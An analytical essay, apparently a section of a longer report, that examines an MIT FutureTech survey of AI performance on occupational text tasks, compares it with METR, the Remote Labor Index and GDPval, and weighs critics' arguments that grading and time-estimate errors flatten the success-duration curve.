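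In 2025 a separate MIT project called NANDA reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss, as *19 structural trends* (2026) summarizes it. That figure bears more directly on returns than the FutureTech study, which graded written answers. Readers could easily confuse the two, but the NANDA figure is unrelated to the 95% at the top of FutureTech's projection for 2029 and to the failure rate on freelance projects that MIT FutureTech cited in April.

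### Freelance projects: from 2.5% to 16.1%

Krainer wrote about AI in the present tense, but the newest models in the study date from August 2025 and were already more than eight months old. At the pace given in the April version, a success rate of 65% would have risen to about 70% by the time the issue came out, and to about 75% by December 2026. Tests of newer models provide better evidence than these extrapolations, though none repeats the survey.

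One of these tests is the Remote Labor Index, whose results match the failure rate of more than 95% in MIT FutureTech's announcement. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. The projects include 3D models, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. An AI agent has to complete each project from beginning to end. Human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

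When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. By July 2026 the best result was 16.1%, or about 39 projects, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the scores in between.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader | 4.17% |
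| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The failure rate that MIT FutureTech cited in April was therefore out of date by July, when the best model failed on about 84% of the projects. Krainer's view that AI falls short still held, since a client who used the best model instead of hiring a professional would have got worse work about five times out of six. But progress showed no sign of levelling off. The odds of success rose more than sevenfold in nine months, whereas they would have risen by about a third at the pace in FutureTech's April version.

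Better models explain only part of that increase. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the July results, reports that the newest models automate substantially more freelance work than earlier ones. A longer excerpt on the website Human Progress adds that the testers paired these models with stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a project in steps. The top score also isn't typical of the new models, since Fable 5 did about twice as well as the runner-up. But even GPT-5.5 did better than any model tested before July.

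AI could do only 2.5% of freelance projects, although about 60% of its answers in the FutureTech survey were usable. The projects average about 25 hours of human work, but length isn't the main reason for the gap, because the April curves give models released in 2025 a success rate of about 56% on text tasks that long. Much of the gap between 56% and 2.5% probably comes from differences in the work required and the standard it must meet. A freelance client may want a working 3D model or a finished video, and the AI has to match a professional's work, not just meet a minimum standard. These differences would also make the survey a poor guide to how soon AI can do whole projects.

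### Office work: GDPval and a tax test

GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with human professionals, is closer to the work in the FutureTech survey. Its tasks involve producing work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, and experts compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its GPT-5.2.

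Claude Opus 4.1 was also one of the newest models in the FutureTech survey. By the time Krainer wrote, newer models were already doing much better on office work than those in the study, at least by OpenAI's account. The description of an intern doing the bare minimum doesn't fit a model that matches or beats a professional in seven out of ten comparisons.

The most recent results are harder to compare with human work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates models against each other, so it can't show how often any of them beats a person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, leads with 1866 points. Meta's Muse Wonder has 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, has 1856, both from October. The margins of error are about 25 points, so the three are effectively tied.

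The tie is relevant to Krainer's question about the investment. If customers can choose between several models that do office work about equally well, AI companies may have to compete on price. AI could then do better work than Krainer expects and still disappoint its investors.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Brand and Burnham review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Even very high scores would therefore not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work from start to finish.

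Surge AI's *DAYJOB* shows that AI agents often fail when the task is less neatly defined. In its tax test, an agent must look through a client's records, notice issues the client may have missed, and produce reliable tax work. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the scoring criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, which leads the GDPval-AA ranking, passed 9.2%.

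On work like this, Krainer's claim that AI needs a lot of human oversight is still right for models released in the second half of 2026. But a 95% threshold is much stricter than "minimally sufficient", and many failed attempts may have been useful to an accountant who checked them. Surge AI also sells training data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in tests that their models fail.

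## Import AI: automation will reach most kinds of work

Krainer doubted that AI was good enough to live up to its promises, but Jack Clark read the same April version as a sign of large economic change. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 452* on 6 April that there might be no "sudden, jagged displacement of workers", but that automation would be "appearing in most places and continually getting better". He warned readers not to be fooled by the word "gradual", and found it hard to see how today's economy could stay as it is if AI keeps progressing.

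Much of Clark's summary is quoted from the study, and it is mostly accurate. In the headline, Clark writes that AI will be good enough for "most text-based tasks" by 2029, but the conclusion drops the limit to text and refers to "most places". Clark also leaves out the researchers' warnings that their projection is an upper bound and that near-perfect work will take years longer.

Clark presents the study as validating the broad trends in METR's work, although the researchers stress the contrast with METR. He has a point about the direction, since both found AI managing longer and longer tasks. But METR's steep curves are the study's main example of a "crashing wave", so it doesn't confirm the pattern METR found.

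Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which made six of the 41 models in the survey. He also leads the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic says includes the team that tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The company benefits if customers believe that AI can do most kinds of work. But Clark also talks about the technology's risks. In September he discussed them, and what companies should do about them, with NPR's Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. His summary of the study is also calmer than Anthropic's announcement of the institute, in which the company predicted "far more dramatic progress" within two years.

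Clark's remark about the economy is his own opinion, since the study has no data on growth or employment. The same issue of Import AI includes some evidence against it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. All four groups thought moderate or rapid progress in AI was more likely than slow progress, yet they expected it to add only about one percentage point to economic growth by 2030. Clark called this surprising and said it was hard to reconcile with the predictions of people at AI companies, including himself. An extra point would still be a big change, because growth in 2025 was only 2.4%.

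### If every desk job changes at once

Clark's reading has a more alarming version. People who lose work to a crashing wave can look for similar work elsewhere. But if AI is getting better at every kind of text work at once, another desk job offers little protection, and people leaving many occupations at the same time would compete for the same openings. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge a similar downside in the July version, where they write that workers may find it "difficult to insulate themselves".

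Suppose an office assistant retrains for legal work. In the July version, models succeeded on 63.9% of text tasks in office support and 49.8% in law, the lowest rate of any job family. At the July pace of about 0.4 log-odds a year, AI would be as good at legal tasks as it now is at office tasks in about a year and a half, before the assistant could finish a two-year course. The move might still be worthwhile if employers are slower to hand legal work over to AI because mistakes in it are expensive.

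A rising tide of automation may also be easier to ignore than a sudden wave. If AI takes over one more routine task each year, workers never have an obvious moment to start retraining, whereas a sudden loss of work forces them to act. The researchers expect gradual change to be visible, but people who rarely try AI on their own work may still miss it.

The alarmed reading depends on AI continuing to improve at a similar pace across all kinds of text work. The study's evidence for this ends with models from August 2025. In METR's November results, models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding, which suggests that progress may be less even from now on. In that case, some desk jobs would take longer to automate than the survey implies.

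### The objection that "most places" goes too far

*Rising Tides*, a post on the Substack newsletter Thinking Aides, accuses Clark of extracting "the rosiest reading possible". Its author, a self-described layperson who drafted the post with help from Anthropic's Claude, praises the study's methods but says that "most places" is not what the study found. Apart from doubts about the graders, the main complaints are that near-perfect performance is years away, so AI isn't ready for work where errors are unacceptable, and that the survey leaves out much blue-collar work and humanities research.

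The complaint about errors is fair, but it concerns AI's reliability rather than how widely it is improving. Most workplaces could be using an AI that fails one time in five, with people checking its answers. The April version itself describes "widespread gains across many tasks simultaneously", which is close to what Clark wrote.

The complaint about scope is stronger, though the post overstates it by saying that the researchers deliberately excluded humanities research. They told GPT-5, which wrote the test questions, to avoid academic demands that "would not normally be expected in day-to-day practice". But such demands are part of a history professor's job, and O*NET lists professors under education, which the survey covers. The format is a better reason for doubt, because a 150-word question and a 700-word answer leave little room for original research.

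The researchers also included blue-collar occupations but had very few answers from them. In the April version, the six job families for farming, repair, production, construction, transportation and cleaning provided 940 of the 17,205 answers, or about 5%. Given the data available at the time, the post was right to be cautious about these occupations.

### Text tasks

The July version better supports the phrase "most places", at least for text tasks. The models produced usable work in every large field, with success rates ranging from about half in legal work to 69.0% in repair.

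Some of these figures come from small samples. Farming has 175 answers, so its margin of error is at least seven percentage points. Legal work has 600 answers and a margin of at least four points, so its true rate could easily be above or below half. The 19-point gap between legal and repair work is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences between fields could be.

A rising tide requires AI to be improving across fields, not just to have high success rates. To check for this, the researchers compared older and newer models on tasks that both had attempted, so that a change in the mix of tasks couldn't distort the result. The models improved by similar amounts in most job families, though they gained more in some than in others. This is the study's best support for Clark's claim about "most places".

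There is less evidence that the rise is gradual in every field. In the April version, the researchers estimated a separate success-duration curve for each job family. The table gives some of the slopes, with a 95% range calculated from the study's standard errors. For comparison, the slope across all fields was -0.31, and the researchers estimated a slope of -1.08 from METR's data.

| Job family (April version) | Answers | Success rate | Slope | 95% range |
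|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 485 | 68.9% | -0.93 | -1.46 to -0.40 |
| Architecture and engineering | 580 | 52.8% | -0.45 | -0.80 to -0.10 |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% | -0.31 | -0.51 to -0.11 |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63.2% | -0.17 | -0.37 to 0.03 |
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% | -0.04 | -0.67 to 0.59 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 120 | 72.5% | -0.13 | -1.27 to 1.01 |
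| Farming, fishing and forestry | 40 | 62.5% | 0.72 | -0.83 to 2.27 |

Personal care is the clearest exception to the rising tide. AI's success rate there falls with task length about as steeply as in METR's results. If AI succeeded at 60% of tasks of one length, it would succeed at only about 37% of tasks ten times as long. AI could therefore handle short text tasks in that field well for some time before it became much use on long ones.

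In 16 of the 22 families, the slope was not statistically different from zero. This is weak evidence for a flat curve in the smallest families, where it mostly reflects a lack of data. The range for repair work is so wide that it includes both zero and METR's slope. The April data therefore support a gradual rise in large fields such as management and office work, but provide very little evidence about repair or farming.

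### All tasks

O*NET also includes tasks that have little to do with text. Only 11,768 of its 18,786 tasks (62.6%) passed the researchers' filter, and by the July version workers had graded answers for about 35% of the full list.

The 62.6% is a majority, but the filter's 10% threshold was easy to pass. Under GPT-4's instructions, help with documentation was enough for a saving of 10% to 25%, so a mostly physical task could pass because of its paperwork. GPT-4 also had to consider technology that might become available within 12 to 24 months, so the 62.6% is partly a forecast, as *Rising Tides* points out. The forecast doesn't inflate the success rates, because workers graded answers written by existing models.

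The filter was also too strict in one way. GPT-4 also estimated how much time AI could save if it were connected to other software or could work with images and sound, but the researchers used only the estimate for text. AI agents that can operate a company's software may be able to do some of the tasks the filter removed.

If AI failed at every task the filter excluded, the July success rate of 60% would fall to about 38% across all O*NET tasks (0.626 × 0.60), and the July projection of 88–97% for 2030 would fall to 55–61%. By this rough estimate, the "most places" claim did not yet hold for work in general with the models surveyed. It would hold by 2030 only if models kept improving at about the same pace or became able to handle more than text.

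Even the 38% may be too high, because a successful answer didn't always complete the whole task. GPT-5 checked how much of the original task each question represented, to catch questions that covered too little of it. In an example from its instructions, a home health aide's task is to help clients bathe, eat and dress, and writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers no more than 10% of that. But a question needed to represent only a meaningful part of the task, not all of it.

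These percentages are shares of tasks, not of working time. O*NET lists each task separately, so a duty that takes up most of the day counts the same as a form someone fills in once a month. An occupation with a few thousand workers can also have as many listed tasks as one with millions.

### Whole jobs

The gap between tasks and jobs is clearest in repair work, which had the highest success rate in both versions. The filter's instructions exclude hands-on equipment repair, so the 69.0% success rate covers only work that could be done in writing, such as preparing an estimate or explaining a fault to a customer.

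The questions may also have been easier, because the researchers told GPT-5 to match each one to the training the occupation normally requires and to use plain, practical language for manual jobs. Usable answers for a mechanic and a lawyer therefore meet different standards, so the higher rate for repair doesn't mean that AI is more capable with engines than with contracts.

Suppose a mechanic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on text tasks and a paralegal spends 32. At the July success rates, AI could produce usable work for tasks that take the mechanic about 2.8 hours and the paralegal about 16. AI did worst in the paralegal's field, so ranking the two jobs by success rate would make the mechanic's look more exposed, even though the paralegal has almost six times as much work exposed to AI.

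Almost every occupation involves some reading and writing, so Clark is probably right that some automation will appear in most jobs. The survey doesn't show that AI could do most of the work in those jobs. That also depends on how easily employers can separate the text tasks from the rest. Mertens and colleagues write that they "do not claim rapid automation potential across all human work".

Clark's broader claim about the economy could still be right even if whole jobs don't disappear, because companies might grow without hiring as many people. Clark describes an experiment by researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, without a matching increase in demand for labor. The new uses were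 concentrated in product development and strategy, so even these firms adopted AI unevenly. They were also young companies in a program that gave them free access to AI and technical help, and an established employer may find it much harder to reorganize.

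## Critics of the method: the survey may make progress look smoother than it is

Clark, Axios and IBM drew different lessons from the study, but all of them accepted that AI's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. If the survey made that decline look more gradual than it is, both the reassuring and the alarming interpretations lose support. Errors in the grades would hide how fast AI is improving at each task, so workers would get less warning than the study predicts. Errors in the task durations would hide how much worse AI does on long tasks than on short ones, so long tasks would protect workers more than the alarming interpretation suggests.

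### Checks on the graders

The researchers screened respondents closely. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues report that the six-month experience rule excluded 21% of the people who tried to take the survey. Another 9.8% failed more than one of four attention checks. The researchers also dropped workers who didn't feel they had enough context to judge the answers. For some occupations they could verify workers' job histories, and the verified workers graded much like the others. By the July version, they had discarded about 43% of the data, up from 34.6% in April, and collected replacements.

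These checks catch people who click at random or invent a job. They can't catch mistakes that careful, experienced graders have in common.

One check may have flattened the curve a little. The researchers excluded workers who gave every model nearly the same score, which is often a sign of boredom. But a worker could honestly give all five answers a 9 on an easy short task, or a 3 on a hard long one. Dropping these honest responses would pull the success rates at both ends toward the middle. It is unclear whether this happened often enough to matter.

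The researchers also tested whether the order of the answers affected the results. About three-quarters of the April grades came from workers who saw the answers in a fixed order, and the researchers randomized the order from 4 February 2026. The curve was flatter with the random order, which is the better design (a slope of -0.22, compared with -0.34 for the fixed order), but the difference could be due to chance. Correcting the earlier grades for position left the overall slope unchanged at -0.31.

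### Tired, generous or suspicious graders

*Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats*, the Thinking Aides post that criticized Clark, includes the objection that graders may have tired on long tasks or judged them charitably. Either would hide how much worse AI does on long tasks. Claude, which helped draft the post, suggested this idea, and there is no data behind it.

The fatigue argument is the less convincing half of the objection. Grading a week-long task takes little more reading than grading a five-minute one, because each instance has about 150 words and each answer has at most 700. Tired graders might well become careless, but there is no obvious reason they would do so more often on the longer tasks.

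Generous grading is more plausible, because graders may give an answer the benefit of the doubt when they can't test it. A waiter can add up three restaurant checks and see that one is wrong. A training specialist reading a plan for a nine-month program can spot a missing section, but can't tell whether the program would produce good supervisors.

Only very generous grading could explain the whole gap with METR. If the April grades for five-minute tasks were right and the true slope was METR's -1.08, AI would succeed on only about 12% of forty-hour tasks, while the April curve gives 51%. Graders would have had to pass about 45% of the unusable answers to those tasks. The slope is also about as flat at stricter standards (-0.30 for a score of 8 or higher and -0.23 for a 9), and a grader who was only giving the benefit of the doubt would probably not go as high as "superior".

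Random mistakes in grading would flatten the curve too, even if graders were equally strict on short and long tasks. Suppose they wrongly pass 20% of unusable answers and wrongly fail 20% of usable ones. If AI's true success rate fell from 90% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, the measured rate would fall only from 74% to 26%.

Mertens and colleagues write in the April version that noise in judging the final output is unlikely to materially bias their estimates. That is too optimistic for a pass-or-fail measure, where random mistakes push the slope toward zero. In this example, such mistakes would shrink the slope by at least 40%. They would also hide improvement over time, so a measured gain of 0.4 log-odds a year would really be about 0.67, and the climb from 10% to 90% success would take six to seven years instead of 11.

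Grading errors alone could turn a slope of -1.08 into -0.27 only if graders were wrong nearly 40% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. That error rate is hard to believe, since their grades clearly separate newer models from older ones and large models from small ones. But only one worker graded each answer, so the survey can't show how often two experienced workers would disagree.

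The same Thinking Aides post suggests that workers may have known they were grading AI. The researchers didn't tell them, but Prolific advertises itself to AI developers as a source of data, and five tidy answers to the same question would make many people suspicious. Some workers may have graded more harshly as a result, and others more leniently. This is a good reason to be cautious about the success rates, but it would affect the slope only if workers' attitudes to AI mattered more on long tasks than on short ones.

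### Guessing how long a task takes

Nobody timed the tasks, so each duration is the grader's own estimate, which can't be checked against public records. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that O*NET and other public datasets don't report how long a single instance of a task takes.

Some of the time estimates are also ambiguous. In the tutoring example, the task is to outline a 30-minute video call, and the recorded duration is 30 minutes. The worker may have meant the time needed to write the outline or the length of the call.

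Most workers estimated how long a task would take after reading the AI answers, which could have influenced them in either direction. A good, quick-looking answer might make a task seem shorter, placing more successes among the short tasks and making the curve look too steep. A long, detailed answer might make the task seem longer and the curve look too flat.

The researchers' test of this problem is weak. A pilot group, which supplied 2.2% of the April data and 0.6% of the July data, estimated the time before seeing any answers. Leaving the pilot out of the April data changed the slope only from -0.311 to -0.316, but removing so few answers could hardly have changed it much. The test also doesn't show what the other participants would have estimated if asked first. The researchers also give a slope of -0.296 for estimates made beforehand, but they list it as covering all 17,205 answers,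 which is hard to reconcile with a pilot of 2.2%.

Even if the estimates are right on average, random errors in them flatten the curve. Some short tasks end up among the long ones and some long tasks among the short ones, which makes the two groups look more alike. As an approximation:

measured slope ≈ true slope × (variance of true log durations ÷ variance of reported log durations)

In the July version, Mertens and colleagues reply that noise could explain the gap with METR only if the time estimates were off by a median factor of 5.5. Errors that large seem unlikely, because half of all two-hour tasks would then have estimates below 22 minutes or above 11 hours.

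However, the researchers appear to have reached the figure of 5.5 by adding simulated errors to the durations that workers reported, as if those reports were accurate. If the reports already contain the errors, much smaller ones are enough. A true slope of -1.08 appears as -0.27 when error makes up three-quarters of the variance in reported durations. To flatten the slope as much by adding errors to accurate reports, the errors need three times the variance of the reports. The added errors are therefore twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the 5.5 falls to its square root, about 2.35, if the errors are already in the reports.

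The table extends this rough calculation, which is not in the study, to smaller errors.

| Median error in the estimates | True slope that would appear as -0.27 |
|---|---|
| None | -0.27 |
| 1.5 times | -0.33 |
| 2 times | -0.54 |
| 2.35 times | -1.08 |

With a median error of 2.35 times, half of all two-hour tasks would have estimates below 51 minutes or above 4 hours 42 minutes. An error of that size is large for a familiar chore but believable for an assignment such as "design a leadership program". The true slope is therefore probably steeper than -0.27 and could easily be twice as steep.

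Several moderate errors could together make a steep slope look as shallow as the survey's, even if none would alone. If workers' time estimates had a median error of a factor of two and graders were wrong about one answer in five, a true slope of -1.08 would appear as roughly -0.33, close to what the survey found. The actual errors may have been smaller, but the researchers' reply considers only one kind of error at a time.

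### A week's work in 700 words

A more basic doubt is whether the survey's long tasks are really long. GPT-5 wrote the task instances, and its instructions called for scenarios that someone could answer well in three pages or fewer. The researchers then limited the models' answers to 700 words, about a page and a half. The one-week task asks for a training program with a curriculum, selection criteria, a budget and a plan for measuring results. A specialist who spent a week on it would presumably talk to managers, check course prices and write much more than 700 words, while the AI had to produce only a summary of that work.

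If workers estimated the time for the whole project but graded only the summary, the longest tasks in the survey are much shorter than they look. In the April version, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.83 between five-minute and forty-hour tasks. If the forty-hour tasks involved only four hours of work, and the tasks in between were shorter in proportion, the slope would be about -0.5. To match METR's slope, the forty-hour tasks would have to involve only about half an hour of work. Someone who already knew what to write might take about that long to draft 700 words.

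This is the most damaging objection to the survey, because better graders or more data wouldn't fix it. The researchers can reply that workers confirmed each instance was realistic and representative, but that doesn't guarantee that a 700-word answer completes the assignment. The July results are good evidence that AI can write a usable outline for a week-long project almost as often as it can complete a short task, but much weaker evidence that it could complete the project.

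The survey leaves out files, software and colleagues, which probably understates the difficulty of long tasks more than that of short ones. A five-minute task often needs only the information in front of the worker, while a week-long project may depend on old documents, several programs and colleagues who change their minds.

METR's tests share part of this weakness. METR researcher Thomas Kwa writes in the post *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026) that its tasks are self-contained and never require an AI to go back and forth with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Since both tests leave out collaboration, its absence can't explain why their curves differ. The survey's lack of files and software might, because METR's agents have to use tools and the models in the survey only had to write.

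### Why METR's curve is steeper

The two studies collected their data differently, and METR also used many tasks that take a person only seconds. Those tasks aren't the main reason the studies' slopes differ, since METR's slope was still -0.99 without the shortest ones.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* got a similar result with METR's public data. When tasks that take under a minute were excluded, the success rate fell by about 7.6 percentage points each time the task length doubled, compared with 7.2 points when they were included. In a similar straight-line fit in the April version of the FutureTech study, the success rate falls by about 7 points each time the task length increases tenfold.

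Pooling 41 models might also have flattened FutureTech's curve. If a strong model and a weak one both have steep curves but fail at different task lengths, their average falls more gradually than either. But the -1.08 from METR's data is a pooled figure too, and the FutureTech researchers report that their curves for single models are not systematically steeper than the pooled one. The surveyed models also perform fairly similarly. In the April data, the curve for models released in 2025 is only about 0.3 log-odds above the curve for older ones, and averaging two curves that close together barely changes the slope.

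The researchers' preferred explanation is the type of work. METR's tasks include implementing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories), and a program usually scores the result. If the function has to give the right output every time, a single bug means failure. Longer tasks leave more room for bugs. An AI that gets each necessary step right 99% of the time would complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37%.

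A memo can be acceptable despite a few mistakes. Suppose a manager accepts a memo if at least 90% of its points are sound, and the AI gets each point right 95% of the time. A memo with 10 points would pass about 91% of the time and one with 100 points about 99% of the time, because a few weak points matter less in a long document. Real memos are more complicated, but the example shows how the same AI could have a steep curve on code and a flat one on office documents even if the survey has no flaws.

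In the FutureTech data, the slope for computing jobs is close to the average for all jobs in both versions. It should be steep if subject matter were the main reason, which suggests that the form of the test matters more than the field. In the survey, a person read a short text about a computing task and judged it, while in METR's tests the code usually had to work.

The researchers' explanation is therefore hard to separate from the critics' objection. The survey's curve is flat partly because a reader's judgment is more forgiving than an automatic test. At work, a meeting agenda is also judged by its readers, so the flat curve describes something real. But mistakes in a budget or a safety plan may come to light months later, and a survey that ends when the grader finishes reading would miss them.

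METR's curve is a disputed standard too. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for using contrived software tasks and for basing its human completion times on a very small and biased sample of people. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen say that experts set the human times for 29% of METR's tasks because METR lacked enough valid timed attempts. Kwa adds that this group includes most of the longer tasks.

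Random errors in these times affect METR's slope less than FutureTech's, because METR's tasks span a range of about 10,000 to one. In FutureTech's April data, the middle 80% of tasks run from 25 minutes to 30 hours, or about 70 to one, so an error of the same size makes short and long tasks much harder to tell apart. METR's choice of tasks may be a bigger problem. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, and Kwa acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. If the newest and longest tasks were included partly because AI fails at them, METR's curve would be steeper than the curve for software work in general.

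### Flat curves in other tests

Kwa's post came out before the FutureTech study, but it contains some support for the idea that a flat curve can be real. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs that OpenAI uses to test models, the price of a job was unrelated to how often a model succeeded. Price should be a reasonable guide to how many hours a job takes, and Kwa couldn't explain the result. FutureTech's graders were not involved in this test.

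Fithian and Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, discuss the FutureTech study in their October 2026 paper on METR's data but don't retest it. They cite it, along with METR's own attempt to measure how well AI understands videos, as a case where the time a person needs for a task is a poor predictor of AI success. Their interpretation differs somewhat from the rising tide, because some tasks may still be much harder for AI than others, even if human time isn't a good way to tell which ones.

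If so, a flat curve is weak evidence that progress will be gradual. Suppose AI did worse on tasks with many conflicting constraints, and such tasks were equally common among short and long ones. A graph of success against duration would be nearly flat, while a graph of success against the number of constraints could be as steep as METR's. Workers who do such tasks could then face a crashing wave that the survey's main chart would not show.

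The nearly flat stretch that Fithian and Nguyen found in METR's curve can't explain the FutureTech result, because it ends at about 30 minutes and most of FutureTech's tasks are longer. METR's curve is steep in the range where most of those tasks fall.

### An experiment that could settle it

The easiest test would be to have two workers independently estimate the duration of the same few hundred instances before they see any answers. If errors in the estimates explain the whole gap with METR, the two workers' estimates would typically differ by more than a factor of three. If the estimates were usually within a factor of 1.5 of each other, random error could explain only a small part of the gap. The test would miss mistakes that both workers make, such as estimating the time for the whole project when the AI has to write only a summary.

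A full test would need people to do the work. Researchers could choose 200 tasks from a range of occupations, each taking between five minutes and a week, and pay two experienced workers to complete each one while being timed. AI agents would get the same files and software, with no limit on the length of the result. Several experts would then grade the results without knowing which came from humans and which from AI. The researchers could also plant errors in some of the documents, such as a wrong total or an invented source, and count how many the experts caught.

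The human-written versions would show whether graders are lenient with all long documents. If graders passed 85% of the human work at every length while AI's success rate fell steeply as documents got longer, lenient grading would not be hiding that fall. If they passed almost every long document, including those with planted errors, the critics would be right that the grading is too generous.

Running each AI several times on the same task would also help show whether a 60% success rate mostly means that AI can do some tasks and not others. According to Fithian and Nguyen, when an AI repeated a task in METR's data, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases.

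Two hundred tasks should be enough to tell the two slopes apart. Scaling up the margin of error from the April version suggests the new slope would be accurate to within about 0.25, and the FutureTech and METR slopes differ by about 0.8. The average April task takes almost 12 hours, and the median hourly wage in that sample was $29, so the human work would cost roughly $140,000, not including grading or AI.

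OpenAI's GDPval already has much of this design, including blind comparisons of AI and professional work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, and the experts reported their own completion times, which reviewers then checked. But only summary figures for those times are public, so outsiders can't plot AI's success against the length of each task. OpenAI could publish that curve without running a new experiment.
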